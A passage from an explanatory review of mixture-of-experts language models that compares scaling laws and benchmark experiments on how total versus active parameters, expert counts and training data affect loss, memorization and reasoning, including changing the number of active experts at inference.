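| 6.2% | 5.2 | 46% |
| 3.1% | 7.2 | 39% |
| 1.55% | 9.4 | 29% |
| 0.78% | 11.2 | 20% |

At 10²⁰ operations, the leverage for 3.1% would be about 4.6, so the benefit grows with the budget.

Since 10²² operations is over 30 times the largest budget in these experiments, the team trained a pilot model, Ling-mini-beta, to check the prediction. It has 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active. It selects 12 of 384 experts for each token and has one shared expert. The team trained it and a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model's loss fell faster at first, but the two models' final losses were within about 0.01 of each other.

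If the pilot's dense-equivalent size is about 6.1 billion, the weight on its total parameters is about 0.65, compared with 0.4 for the small models of Ludziejewski and colleagues. The pilot has much smaller experts than those models and selects more of them, and it saw about 1,200 tokens per active parameter, compared with 50 in theirs. These differences probably raised the value of its stored parameters. However, the pilot is a single pair of runs, and its two models also differ in depth and width.

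### A law with a best activation ratio

Researchers at Tencent fitted a law with more inputs. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, ran 446 experiments, using 268 for the fit and 88 to check it. The models in the fit had up to 3.4 billion total parameters, and the checks went up to 9 billion. Their law is

L = Q · (1/N^α + k/N_act^α + h · N_act/N) + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/N_act^α + ε

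where N is the total parameter count and ε is the loss that no model can remove. Q depends on the number of experts selected and the share of them that are shared. It is smallest with about 7 selected experts, of which 31% are shared.

Both counts lower the loss, through terms with the same exponent (α = 0.238) and similar coefficients (38.1 for the total and 31.1 for the active count). The term h · N_act/N works against the active count and becomes important when a large share of the model is in use. As a result, each total size has a best activation ratio:

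| Total parameters | Best ratio by loss alone | Best ratio after weighing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 40% | 9% |
| 235 billion | 27% | 6% |
| 671 billion | 22% | 5% |
| 1 trillion | 20% | 5% |

For the last column, Zhao and colleagues raised the active count in steps of 1% of the total until a step lowered the loss by less than 0.005. The best ratio depends on the threshold chosen, and with 0.001 it is 11% for 1 trillion parameters. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 32 billion active parameters out of a trillion. Its ratio of 3.2% is below the best ratio under either threshold, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the developer's interest in lower costs.

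Larger models still need more active parameters, even though the best ratio of active to total parameters falls as models grow. The formula makes this ratio proportional to N^(−0.19), so a model with ten times the total parameters should have about 6.4 times the active parameters.

The rise in loss above the best ratio may come from how Zhao and colleagues varied the active count, which is the explanation they give. They made each expert wider and used fewer experts to keep the total constant, so the models with the most active parameters had few experts to choose from. The law of Ludziejewski and colleagues predicts no such rise across the 1.1-billion-parameter designs above. For models trained on 31 billion tokens each, it predicts the lowest loss for the dense model, followed by the model with 2 experts and then the model with 4.

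### Larger grids in 2026

The earlier experiments often changed several features of the experts at once, which was a weakness. Li and colleagues varied the number of experts and their size separately, in over 2,000 training runs. Their models had 10 million to 300 million active parameters and up to 6.6 billion total parameters, and were trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter.

In models with at least 50 million active parameters, loss kept falling as total parameters grew, even when the model stored 128 times as many feed-forward parameters as it used. Adding experts and enlarging them both lowered the loss, but the best expert size barely changed as the total grew, so Li and colleagues recommend increasing the total mainly by adding experts. At 10 and 20 million active parameters, MoE models did not beat dense ones. When Li and colleagues trained these models on 20 and 5 times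 as much data, respectively, the results resembled those at 50 million, so the cause was probably too little training rather than their small size.

As a control, they also split a dense model's feed-forward network into as many as 8 smaller ones and kept all of them active, with either equal weights or weights from a learned router. Total and active parameters stayed the same, but performance got worse. The benefit of MoE models in the main experiment therefore seems to come from the added parameters rather than from splitting the network.

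Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, compared how well each count predicts loss across models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters, all trained on the same number of tokens. Total parameters alone explained 92.6% of the variation in the logarithm of loss, and active parameters alone explained 64.1%. These percentages depend on which models the researchers chose to train, because a count can explain more of the variation in loss when it varies more across the sample. They do not measure how much loss would change if one count doubled.

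Their fitted law is more informative:

L ∝ N^(−0.052) · (experts in the pool)^(0.023) · (experts selected)^(−0.018)

Selecting more experts per token lowers the loss. Adding experts while keeping total parameters fixed raises it slightly, because the rest of the model has to shrink.

This law and the one from Zhao and colleagues can both be applied to the two variants of Qwen3-30B-A3B proposed earlier, one with a larger pool and one that selects more experts.

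| Law | 256 experts, 8 selected | 128 experts, 16 selected |
|---|---|---|
| Liew and colleagues | Loss falls 1.9% | Loss falls 1.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Loss falls by 0.024 | Loss falls by 0.006 |

Both laws favor the larger pool, but both also predict some effect from the other change. The 0.006 figure is about as large as the average error Zhao and colleagues report, and it is low partly because their law penalizes selecting more than about 7 experts. Li and colleagues dispute that penalty because the best number of experts to select changed with model size in their runs. The model is also far larger than any either group trained, so the predictions are only a rough guide.

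Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, control computation per token, active parameters and total parameters separately, because the active parameter count leaves out the computation that attention uses to compare tokens. In their experiments, training used 7 to 17 operations per token for each active parameter, compared with 6 in the usual rule.

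Across more than 670 models, with training budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, the range of designs with nearly the lowest loss widened as the budget grew. This may help explain why developers of large models can choose quite different activation ratios without an obvious penalty.

### Disagreements about expert size and the best ratio

Researchers define granularity in different ways, so their recommendations look further apart than they are. Dividing the hidden width by the width of one expert puts them on a common scale, where a higher number means smaller experts:

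| Study | Best value as published | Hidden width ÷ expert width |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Greater Leverage* | 8 to 12 | 4 to 6 |
| Liew and colleagues | 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 |
| Li and colleagues, 50 million active | 1/4 to 1/2 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Li and colleagues, 110 million active | 1/8 to 1/4 | 1 to 2 |
| Li and colleagues, 300 million active | 1/8 or less | 2 or more |

The figures for Li and colleagues assume the standard dense design, with a feed-forward width four times the hidden width. Qwen3-30B-A3B is at 2.7 on this scale.

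The Ling team's *Towards Greater Leverage* and Liew and colleagues largely agree on the best expert size. Li and colleagues recommend larger experts, and argue that the Ling team changed the size and number of experts together. Model size probably also explains part of the disagreement, since the best expert size in Li and colleagues' results shrinks as the active parameter count grows. Load balancing matters too, because the Ling team found that uneven routing shifts the optimum toward larger experts. The 2024 study of fine-grained experts had found no optimum, only steady improvement as experts shrank. The Ling team notes that it tested smaller experts than that study did and tuned the training settings separately for each compute budget.

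The conflicting advice on the best activation ratio has a simpler cause, which is that researchers hold different things fixed:

| Study | Held fixed | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Greater Leverage* | Computation per token and training tokens | Largest pool tested |
| Li and colleagues | Active parameters and training tokens | Largest total tested |
| Abnar and colleagues | Training compute | Sparsest models tested |
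| Abnar and colleagues | Training compute and total parameters | A middle level that depends on size and budget |
| Zhao and colleagues | Total parameters and training tokens | 20% to 43% of parameters active |

When active parameters are fixed, adding total parameters usually lowers the loss, with diminishing returns. This holds for models with roughly 50 million to 1 billion active parameters that store up to about 128 times as many feed-forward parameters as they use, except when they have too little training data. There is a best ratio of total to active parameters only when the total is limited, because making the model sparser then means using fewer active parameters.

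Pretraining loss therefore depends on both total and active parameters. Adding active parameters at a fixed total and a fixed number of tokens also lowers the loss over most of the range tested. The share due to total parameters is less certain, because the two estimates above, 0.4 and 0.65, come from experiments with different designs and amounts of data.

### Why lower loss does not settle benchmark scores

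Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, but a benchmark may depend on a small and unusual part of that text. Suppose one token in twenty requires a step of reasoning. If a sparser model lowers its loss by 0.05 on the other nineteen but raises it by 0.2 on that one, its average loss still improves by about 0.04. It would do worse on a benchmark made up of such steps. This split is plausible because inactive experts add storage but no computation.

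Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser ones with the same loss, though scores on most other tasks followed loss closely. The weights estimated from loss therefore cannot simply be applied to benchmark scores.

Models with nearly the same loss can have very different benchmark scores. Ling-mini-beta and its dense counterpart finished training with losses about 0.01 apart, but *Towards Greater Leverage* reports that the dense model scores 48.0 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, while Ling-mini-beta scores 35.7. On HumanEval-Plus, a programming test, Ling-mini-beta leads by 51.8 to 35.4.

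## Training experiments scored on benchmarks

To find out whether benchmark scores follow active or total parameters, researchers have to train a grid of models on the same data, changing one setting at a time, and test every model. A single pair, such as Ling-mini-beta and its dense counterpart, is not enough. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* and found that adding experts kept improving recall but eventually made performance on mathematics worse.

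### A grid of models and four benchmarks

Nakamura and colleagues' main models have 16 layers and follow the design of Mixtral, an open MoE model from the French company Mistral. The width is 512, 1,024 or 2,048. Each layer has 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 experts, except at the largest width, where the maximum is 128. The router selects 2, 4, 8 or 16 of them. Every model trained on the same 125 billion tokens: 43 billion of web text, 32 billion of mathematics, 49 billion of scientific and reference works, and 1 billion of code.

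The two benchmarks representing memorization are TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description. The two reasoning benchmarks are GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and GSM-Plus, which contains altered versions of those problems. Besides accuracy, Nakamura and colleagues recorded task loss, the model's average error in predicting the tokens of the correct answer.

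When Nakamura and colleagues added experts without changing the width or the number of experts selected per token, pretraining loss fell and both memorization benchmarks improved. Scores on GSM8K and GSM-Plus, which test math word problems, also improved at first, but with more experts still, they got worse even though pretraining loss kept falling.

The early improvement is evidence against the claim that scores follow only active parameters. If mathematics scores did, adding experts would not have changed them, even at first.

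The pretraining text included the GSM8K training problems and synthetic problems derived from them, so the larger models might have memorized them. Nakamura and colleagues removed this material and trained again. Scores were lower, but they still rose and then fell. Models with 32 layers showed the same pattern.

Like sparsity, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) can change how well a model scores on mathematics at a given pretraining loss. This effect appeared in models with 16 experts, of which the router selected 2.

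### The effect of active computation

Models that selected more experts per token did better on mathematics, both among models with the same pretraining loss and among models with the same total parameter count. On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, the error rate followed pretraining loss closely regardless of sparsity.

This result goes beyond Jelassi and colleagues' theorem and shortest-path test, in which only wider models had more active parameters. Nakamura and colleagues changed the number of selected experts without changing the width, and mathematics performance still improved. They also found that the number selected had a negligible effect when the active parameter count stayed constant. The amount of computation per token seems to matter, rather than the number of experts that share it.

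Models with more active parameters reached a lower task loss on mathematics before it began to rise, and the rise began at a lower pretraining loss. Increasing total parameters helped on all four benchmarks when models had few active parameters, but among models with many, denser ones did best on mathematics.

Every model saw the same number of tokens, so a model with twice the active parameters needed about twice the training compute. The grid shows that active parameters help reasoning, but it does not show that adding them is the most compute-efficient way to improve it.

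### Tokens per parameter as a cause

Nakamura and colleagues attribute the decline to the amount of training data. They find that reasoning accuracy peaks at about 20 training tokens per total parameter and is lower when a model has too many or too few parameters for its data. Memorization keeps improving as this ratio falls. For dense models, 20 tokens per parameter is also the well-known rule of thumb for the lowest loss from a given amount of compute.

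The proposed mechanism is that adding experts divides the same training text among more of them, so each learns from less of it. The extra parameters help a model store facts, but an expert that has seen few worked problems may not learn the method for solving them. In Ghosh and colleagues' analysis, estimation error grows with the parameters of all the experts, which gives this idea some theoretical support.

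The published settings show where the peak should fall. Each expert has three matrices, each with one side equal to the model's width and the other twice that, so it has 6 × width² parameters per layer. Dividing 125 billion tokens by the expert parameters in all 16 layers gives these ratios:

| Experts per layer | Width 512 | Width 1,024 | Width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 621 | 155 | 39 |
| 16 | 310 | 78 | 19 |
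| 32 | 155 | 39 | 10 |
| 64 | 78 | 19 | 5 |
| 128 | 39 | 10 | 2 |
| 256 | 19 | 5 | not trained |

Counting attention and embeddings would lower these ratios somewhat, mostly in the smallest models. The ratio reaches 20 at around 256 experts in the narrowest models, 64 in the middle ones and 16 in the widest. The narrowest models therefore barely reach the peak even with the largest number of experts, which probably explains why extra experts did not hurt the models with the fewest active parameters.

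The table cannot show whether the decline comes from a shortage of data or from some other problem with large pools of experts, such as the difficulty of choosing well among them. Every model was trained on 125 billion tokens, so a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter always means a total of about 6 billion parameters. Separating the two causes would require training one of the declining models on much more mathematics to see whether it recovers.

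A 2025 study by Roberts and colleagues, which Nakamura and colleagues cite, indirectly supports the data explanation. It found that performance on knowledge questions improves more with larger models, while performance on code improves more with additional data.

### Code, voting and reinforcement learning

To see whether the pattern was limited to arithmetic, Nakamura and colleagues trained another set of models on 95 billion tokens of educational Python code, seen over four passes, and 30 billion tokens of web text. They tested these models on HumanEval and MBPP, which ask for short programs, and counted only first attempts. Larger pools again helped models with few active parameters, while models with many active parameters did best with denser designs. Scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag still improved as the pool grew.

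Most current models receive further training after pretraining, and they can use extra computation on each question. Nakamura and colleagues tested whether either would make up for the sparser models' weaker results.

The extra computation was majority voting, in which each model wrote 128 solutions to every GSM8K problem and its most frequent answer counted. The further training used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several solutions to a problem and training favors those that score above the group's average. It ran for 105 steps on GSM8K's training problems. Both methods raised accuracy overall, but accuracy still declined at large total parameter counts. Running GRPO on a different set of mathematics problems gave the same result.

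The decline shrank as the number of votes increased for models that selected 8 experts, but grew for those that selected 2. After the GSM8K-related text was removed from pretraining, reinforcement learning did change the pattern somewhat. Nakamura and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

Both tests were also small by current standards. Solutions were limited to 1,024 tokens, so the models had little room to work through a problem, check the result and try again. The results show that modest amounts of voting and reinforcement learning do not make up for excessive sparsity, but they are weaker evidence about models that write long chains of reasoning.

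### How far 125 billion tokens can take the argument

The grid's main limit is that all its models were trained on the same amount of data. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that more data could shift the best design toward sparser models, even for reasoning. They defend the choice by arguing that developers also tend to train models of the same generation on the same number of tokens.

Alibaba, however, trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, nearly 300 times as many as Nakamura and colleagues used. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, that is about 1,200 tokens per total parameter, so a peak at 20 would leave plenty of room for more experts. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 15 for each of its trillion parameters, which would put it just past the peak. The grid doesn't show whether the peak stays at 20 for models this large, but the two cases suggest that data shortage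 is a realistic concern for only some released models.

Nakamura and colleagues trained one model on a trillion tokens. It has a width of 2,048 and 16 experts, of which the router selects 2.

| Benchmark | 125 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.9% | 53.5% |
| HellaSwag | 42.6% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 31.8% | 36.3% |
| GSM-Plus | 18.8% | 21.4% |

Training on eight times the tokens almost doubled the TriviaQA score but added only 4.5 points on GSM8K. Nakamura and colleagues blame the small gain on a shortage of good mathematical text. Most of the new text came from the web. According to the published list of sources, the larger corpus has about 66 billion tokens of mathematics, only twice as many as the smaller one, and mathematics fell from 26% to 7% of the text. The small GSM8K gain is therefore compatible with the idea that reasoning needs more data.

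The run also leaves the main question open, because a model with 16 experts at this width was already near the peak. Testing the model with 128 experts would be informative. The run does show that the type of training data can matter more than either parameter count, since the TriviaQA score rose by 25.6 points without any change in the model's size.

### Dense and MoE models compared by total size

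Jelassi and colleagues had earlier pretrained language models to see whether the division they found in phone-book and shortest-path tasks would appear with ordinary text. Their models have 20 layers, with widths from 256 to 4,096 for the dense models and from 256 to 1,024 for the MoE models. Most of the MoE models have 8 to 64 experts, and the router always selects 2.

The researchers trained one collection of models on educational web text, synthetic textbooks and Wikipedia, and another on mathematics. Training used about 63 billion tokens per model. They averaged scores within three groups of benchmarks: five on world knowledge, including TriviaQA; nine on commonsense, including HellaSwag; and five on mathematics, including GSM8K.

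On world knowledge, MoE models roughly matched dense models with the same total parameter count, however few parameters were active. This implies a weight of nearly 1 on total parameters when estimating dense-equivalent size. On commonsense and mathematics, MoE models scored below dense models with the same total, and increasing the active count helped more than adding experts.

Jelassi and colleagues also looked for signs that the MoE models had memorized mathematics problems instead of learning to solve them. They compared accuracy on 6,319 problems that the models had seen once in training with accuracy on similar test problems. Among models with more than 159 million parameters, the gap was larger for MoE models than for dense ones. The experts' extra storage apparently helped more with problems the models had seen than with new ones.

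The results change when the models are matched by loss. Jelassi and colleagues report perplexity, a transformation of loss. At the same perplexity, MoE models did better than dense ones on world knowledge and about equally well on commonsense and mathematics. Nakamura and colleagues, however, found that sparser models did worse on mathematics at the same loss.

The amount of data per parameter may explain the difference. Judging by the widths and expert counts, Jelassi and colleagues' largest MoE model has roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters, so it was trained on around 20 tokens per parameter. Few, if any, of Jelassi and colleagues' models would have been far enough past Nakamura and colleagues' peak to show a decline. This would also explain why extra experts improved their reasoning scores little but did not clearly lower them.

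### Reading comprehension at equal loss

When Abnar and colleagues compared models with equal loss, the sparser ones did worse on reading comprehension, where the answer depends on a passage supplied with the question, but not on language understanding, commonsense or world knowledge.

Abnar and colleagues suggest that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension because they do less computation per token. This is plausible, because stored facts help less when the passage contains the answer, but the model still has to find the answer and connect it to the question. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but they found that prompting models to write out their reasoning helped MoE models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. If too little computation is the problem, generating more tokens may partly make up for it.

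A sparser model can still be the better choice, because it usually reaches a lower loss for a given training budget, which can outweigh this disadvantage.

At equal loss, Abnar and colleagues saw no special advantage for sparser models on world knowledge, while Jelassi and colleagues saw a consistent one. The training text may explain the difference, since Jelassi and colleagues deliberately included Wikipedia and the benchmarks' training sets, which gave the experts many relevant facts to store.

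### Fixing the total and the training compute

An experiment can also fix the total parameter count and vary the share of parameters that is active. Li, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, trained models with about 2, 3 and 7 billion total parameters and made roughly 9% to 58% of the parameters active. This approach suits a developer with limited memory, because each added expert takes up more of it.

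The researchers first searched for a good MoE design so that a poor choice of layers or expert sizes would not distort the comparison. They settled on one dense layer followed by MoE layers with a shared expert. They adjusted the learning rate and batch size to each model's size and data. Training compute was the same for all models of the same total size, so those with fewer active parameters trained on more tokens.

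The table below shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter models. Error is measured in bits per character, a form of loss that does not depend on how a model divides text into tokens. The last column comes from separate runs in which every model trained on 130 billion tokens, regardless of compute.

| Activation ratio | Tokens at fixed compute (billions) | Error at fixed compute | Error at fixed compute, repeating 68 billion tokens | Error with 130 billion tokens |
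|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 605 | 0.4665 | | |
| 11% | 511 | 0.4624 | 0.4656 | 0.4808 |
| 13% | 443 | 0.4580 | 0.4618 | 0.4763 |
| 16% | 390 | 0.4571 | 0.4601 | 0.4737 |
| 20% | 316 | 0.4543 | 0.4590 | 0.4703 |
| 26% | 250 | 0.4580 | 0.4597 | 0.4681 |
| 30% | 221 | 0.4588 | 0.4603 | |
| 53% | 130 | 0.4670 | | 0.4664 |
| 100% (dense) | 68 | 0.4736 | 0.4736 | 0.4594 |

The best activation ratio is about 20% when training compute is fixed. But when the number of training tokens is fixed, error keeps falling as more parameters become active, all the way to a dense model. The 20% optimum is therefore a compromise between computing more on each token and training on more tokens, and isn't evidence that activating a larger share of a model harms it.

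The two runs at 53% used nearly identical settings and differed by 0.0006, which gives an idea of the noise. In the fixed-compute column, the run at 20% leads its neighbors by several times that amount. In the repeated-data column, the runs at 20% and 26% are practically tied.

The fixed-token runs also allow an estimate of dense-equivalent size. The model with 20% of its parameters active has 1.31 billion active and 6.52 billion total. Li, Lo and colleagues trained dense models of 2.15 and 3.29 billion parameters on similar amounts of data, with errors of 0.4808 and 0.4684. Interpolating between these errors, the MoE model matches a dense model of about 3.1 billion parameters, which corresponds to a weight of roughly 0.5 on the total. The model with 11% active gives the same weight. At 53% active the weight falls to about 0.15, but the active and total counts are so close that a small interpolation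 error changes it a lot.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had earlier reported that an MoE model with 16 billion total parameters and 2.5 billion active performed on par with a 7-billion-parameter dense model trained on the same amount of data. That result, which Li, Lo and colleagues cite, implies a similar weight, about 0.55.

### Whether the best ratio is constant

The best ratio was also about 20% for the models with 2 and 3 billion parameters. Li, Lo and colleagues conclude that the best ratio does not depend on model size, at least within this range. Abnar and colleagues found instead that larger models should be sparser, but Li, Lo and colleagues suspect that their larger models had too little training.

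The two results may be easier to reconcile than they appear, because Abnar and colleagues' best sparsity also fell as compute grew. Li, Lo and colleagues increased both total size and compute about threefold from their smallest model to their largest, so the effects of size and compute could have canceled out. A threefold range is also too narrow to rule out a slow change.

Many released models are much sparser. Raschka's LLM Architecture Gallery lists several with around 3% of their parameters active, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 49 billion of 1.6 trillion, and Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, with 17 billion of 594 billion. The fixed-total experiment doesn't cover developers who can use more memory, so it doesn't show that the developers of these models made a mistake.

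Part of the MoE model's lead over the 7-billion-parameter dense model may come from the dense model's shortage of training data. At equal compute, the dense model saw only 10.5 tokens per parameter, about half of what Li, Lo and colleagues consider sufficient. The 2-billion-parameter comparison is fairer, since the dense model there saw 30 tokens per parameter. The best MoE model still had a lower error in that comparison, 0.4857 compared with 0.4921.

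### Benchmark scores and repeated data

The best MoE model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model with the same compute. Because good text is limited, Li, Lo and colleagues repeated the experiment using only the dense model's 68 billion tokens, shuffling and reusing them until the MoE model had used the same compute. With 20% of its parameters active, the model made about 4.6 passes over the data, and its error rose from 0.4543 to 0.4590, still well below the dense model's 0.4736. When it instead trained twice on half of its original 316 billion tokens, the error hardly changed.

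Benchmark scores were more sensitive. Li, Lo and colleagues gave the models further training on example answers and then tested them on 16 benchmarks. They compared the MoE model with a dense one that had received twice the pretraining compute. These are the averages for each of their categories:

| Category | Dense, twice the compute | MoE, 20% active, new data | MoE, 20% active, repeated data |
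|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (4 benchmarks) | 26.4 | 27.3 | 23.5 |
| Reasoning (3) | 28.4 | 29.6 | 32.2 |
| Comprehensive (2) | 39.5 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Mathematics (2) | 11.6 | 15.6 | 10.2 |
| Code (5) | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.9 |

With new data, the MoE model led on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Its largest lead was in mathematics, so a sparse model with enough training data is not necessarily worse at reasoning. This fits Nakamura and colleagues' explanation, since the MoE model was trained on 48 tokens per total parameter, compared with 20 for the dense model.

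When training data was repeated, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 32.9% to 24.6%, about what random guessing would achieve. Repeated text gives the model no new facts to store, so extra capacity for facts is less useful.

Li, Lo and colleagues conclude that repetition had little effect on reasoning, and even improved it after the further training. But the higher average reasoning score depends on one benchmark, MuSR, where the score rose from 35.6 to 48.9. The model trained on repeated data did worse on the other two reasoning benchmarks and on both mathematics benchmarks. It is safer to conclude that repetition is acceptable when judged by loss but lowers scores on many of these benchmarks.

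With less than 20% of their parameters active, the MoE models overtook the dense model on knowledge after the further training but remained clearly behind in mathematics. With more than 20% active, the MoE models tested straight after pretraining beat the dense model on knowledge but lost to it on reasoning. The loss was less expected because these models had more active parameters than the sparser ones. The dense model's extra compute complicates this comparison.

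### What counts as reasoning

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers sort the benchmarks. The same test can count as memorization in one experiment and reasoning in another:

| Benchmark | Nakamura and colleagues | Jelassi and colleagues | Li, Lo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Memorization | Commonsense, grouped with reasoning | Reasoning |
| Natural Questions | Not used | World knowledge | Reasoning |
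| PIQA, SIQA and SciQ | Not used | Commonsense, grouped with reasoning | Knowledge |

Nakamura and colleagues found that HellaSwag scores kept improving as they added experts, and they use the benchmark as evidence about memorization. Jelassi and colleagues include it in a group where MoE models fell short of dense models with the same total number of parameters. These results are compatible because a score can rise with the number of experts and still be lower than that of an equally large dense model. But an average labeled "reasoning" may include several tests that depend heavily on stored knowledge. The clearest contrast is between trivia questions and mathematics, which these researchers label more consistently.

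The results below use each group's own categories.

| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Effect on knowledge | Effect on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | Width, experts selected, training tokens | Experts in the pool | Improves throughout | Improves, then worsens in models with many active parameters |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Total parameters, training tokens | Experts selected | Follows pretraining loss | Improves as more are selected |
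| Jelassi and colleagues | Layers, experts selected, training tokens | Width, experts in the pool | Follows total parameters | Follows active parameters more closely |
| Abnar and colleagues | Pretraining loss | Sparsity | Little effect | Little effect on commonsense; reading comprehension worsens with sparsity |
| Li, Lo and colleagues | Total parameters, training compute | Activation ratio | Best near 20% active; suffers when data repeats | Best near 20% active; mathematics lags in sparser models |

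## Changing the number of active experts in one model

Anyone running an MoE model can change its top-k, the number of experts the router selects for each token. This changes the active parameter count but not the stored weights, the total parameter count or the pretraining data. Nakamura and colleagues, by contrast, had to train a separate model for each top-k.

The drawback is that training fits the weights to one top-k value. At another value, the score falls partly because of this mismatch, so the drop overstates how much active parameters contribute. Training one model at several values avoids this problem, but the model may do worse at each value than one trained for that value alone, because the same weights have to work for all of them.

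### How much a mismatch costs

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization*, measured both effects. They started from a model with 20 billion total parameters and 96 experts per layer, which they had trained on a trillion tokens with one expert selected. They then trained several copies for another 80 billion tokens, each with a different number of experts. In one copy, each layer used a random number from 1 to 6. These are some of their MMLU scores:

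| Experts selected in further training | Tested with 1 expert | Tested with 6 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | |
| 6 | 35.5% | 54.3% |
| 1 to 6, at random | 51.7% | 53.6% |

The model trained with 6 active experts scores 18.8 points lower when it runs with only 1. The model trained with 1 expert scores only 2.3 points below the model trained and run with 6, so almost nine-tenths of the loss comes from running a model with a different number of experts than it was trained with. Using 6 experts instead of 1 roughly triples the active parameters, from 0.5 billion to about 1.5 billion, so the 2.3 points amount to about 5 points for each tenfold increase in active parameters.

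The copy trained at random settings scored less than a point below the specialized copies at both ends of the range. Starting every copy from a one-expert model may have favored the one-expert setting, but the mismatch also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained models from scratch.

Selecting more experts than in training doesn't help an ordinary model either. In *Elastic MoE*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open MoE models at their usual settings, then tested them with half and twice as many routed experts. Halving the number lowered the average score on nine benchmarks by 2.0 to 6.0 points, and doubling it lowered the average by 0.1 to 0.6 points.

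Gu and colleagues argue that the added experts had rarely processed the same token as the usual ones during training, so their outputs did not combine well. They then fine-tuned the models on more varied combinations, drawing each token's experts at random from a longer list of the router's top choices. Doubling the number of active experts in the fine-tuned models raised the average score by 1.2 to 1.4 points. The lack of a gain in ordinary models is therefore poor evidence that active parameters don't matter.

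### Halving the experts of a finished model

*Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Chen and Yao, 2026) traced much of the damage to how the model weights its experts. The router gives every expert in a layer a probability, and the model divides the selected experts' probabilities by their sum so that the weights add up to one.

In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the 8 selected experts hold only 18% of the probability on average, so this step multiplies their weights by about 5.5. With only 4 experts selected, the sum is smaller and the multiplier larger, and each remaining expert counts for more than it did in training. Chen and Yao's correction separates the two roles of top-k:

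wᵢ = pᵢ / (sum of p over the top k₂ experts), for each of the top k₁ experts

Here pᵢ is the router's probability for expert i, and wᵢ is the weight given to that expert's output. The model runs k₁ experts, and k₂ controls how heavily their outputs are weighted. Standard code sets k₁ and k₂ equal.

Chen and Yao halved the number of active routed experts in two models without retraining, from 8 to 4 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and from 10 to 5 in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The best k₂ was 16 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one.

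| Model and benchmark | Usual number of experts | Half, standard weights | Half, corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B-A3B, MMLU | 81.65% | 77.00% | 81.30% |
| 35B-A3B, GSM8K | 95.0% | 88.4% | 94.4% |
| 397B-A17B, MMLU | 89.45% | 87.35% | 88.90% |
| 397B-A17B, GSM8K | 96.6% | 92.4% | 95.8% |

Every loss in the table is statistically significant with standard weights, but none is with corrected weights. On C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese, the smaller model showed no significant loss at any setting tested. The larger model lost 2.9 points when reduced from 10 experts to 8 with standard weights, but only 0.8 points when reduced to 5 with corrected weights.

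Halving the number of active routed experts in the 35B model removes only about 17% of its active parameters, or 0.08 decades, because attention and the other shared parts still run. These results are therefore weaker evidence than they might seem that half the active experts are unnecessary. The uncorrected MMLU loss of 4.65 points would imply a slope of 58 points per decade, which is implausible. The corrected loss of 0.35 points implies about 4 points per decade, close to the estimate from Wang and colleagues' models. However, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 1 point or more, so a slope of 12 points per decade could have gone unnoticed.

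The correction also does more than undo the mismatch in weights. Setting k₂ to 8 in the smaller model gives each remaining expert the same weight it would have had with all 8 active, but the MMLU loss is still 3.1 points. The loss disappears only at k₂ = 16, which makes the weights lower than in training. If lower weights would also improve the model with all 8 experts, the true loss from halving the number of active experts is larger than 0.35 points.

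### The right experts matter more than their weights

Chen and Yao also kept 8 experts active in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and changed how the model chose or weighted them. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better:

| Experts used | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Router's top 8, with the router's weights | 6.64 |
| Router's top 8, with equal weights | 9.95 |
| 8 drawn at random using the router's probabilities | 27.22 |
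| 8 drawn at random with equal chances | 117.39 |

The active parameter count is the same in every row, but perplexity varies almost eighteenfold. Replacing the router's choices does far more harm than ignoring its weights. This helps explain why a simple change of weights can repair so much when the best-ranked experts still run. An active parameter's contribution therefore depends on the router finding a suitable expert among those the model stores. Because the model never trained with random experts, these figures, too, exaggerate the effect.

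### Halving followed by retraining

Brief retraining lets the weights adapt to fewer active experts. In *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation*, Lv, Sheng and colleagues (2026) cut the active experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B from 8 to 4, then trained the model to imitate the original. Its average over 11 benchmarks fell from 74.9 to 73.0. Active parameters fell from 3.35 billion to about 2.45 billion, so the model lost about 14 points per tenfold reduction in active parameters.

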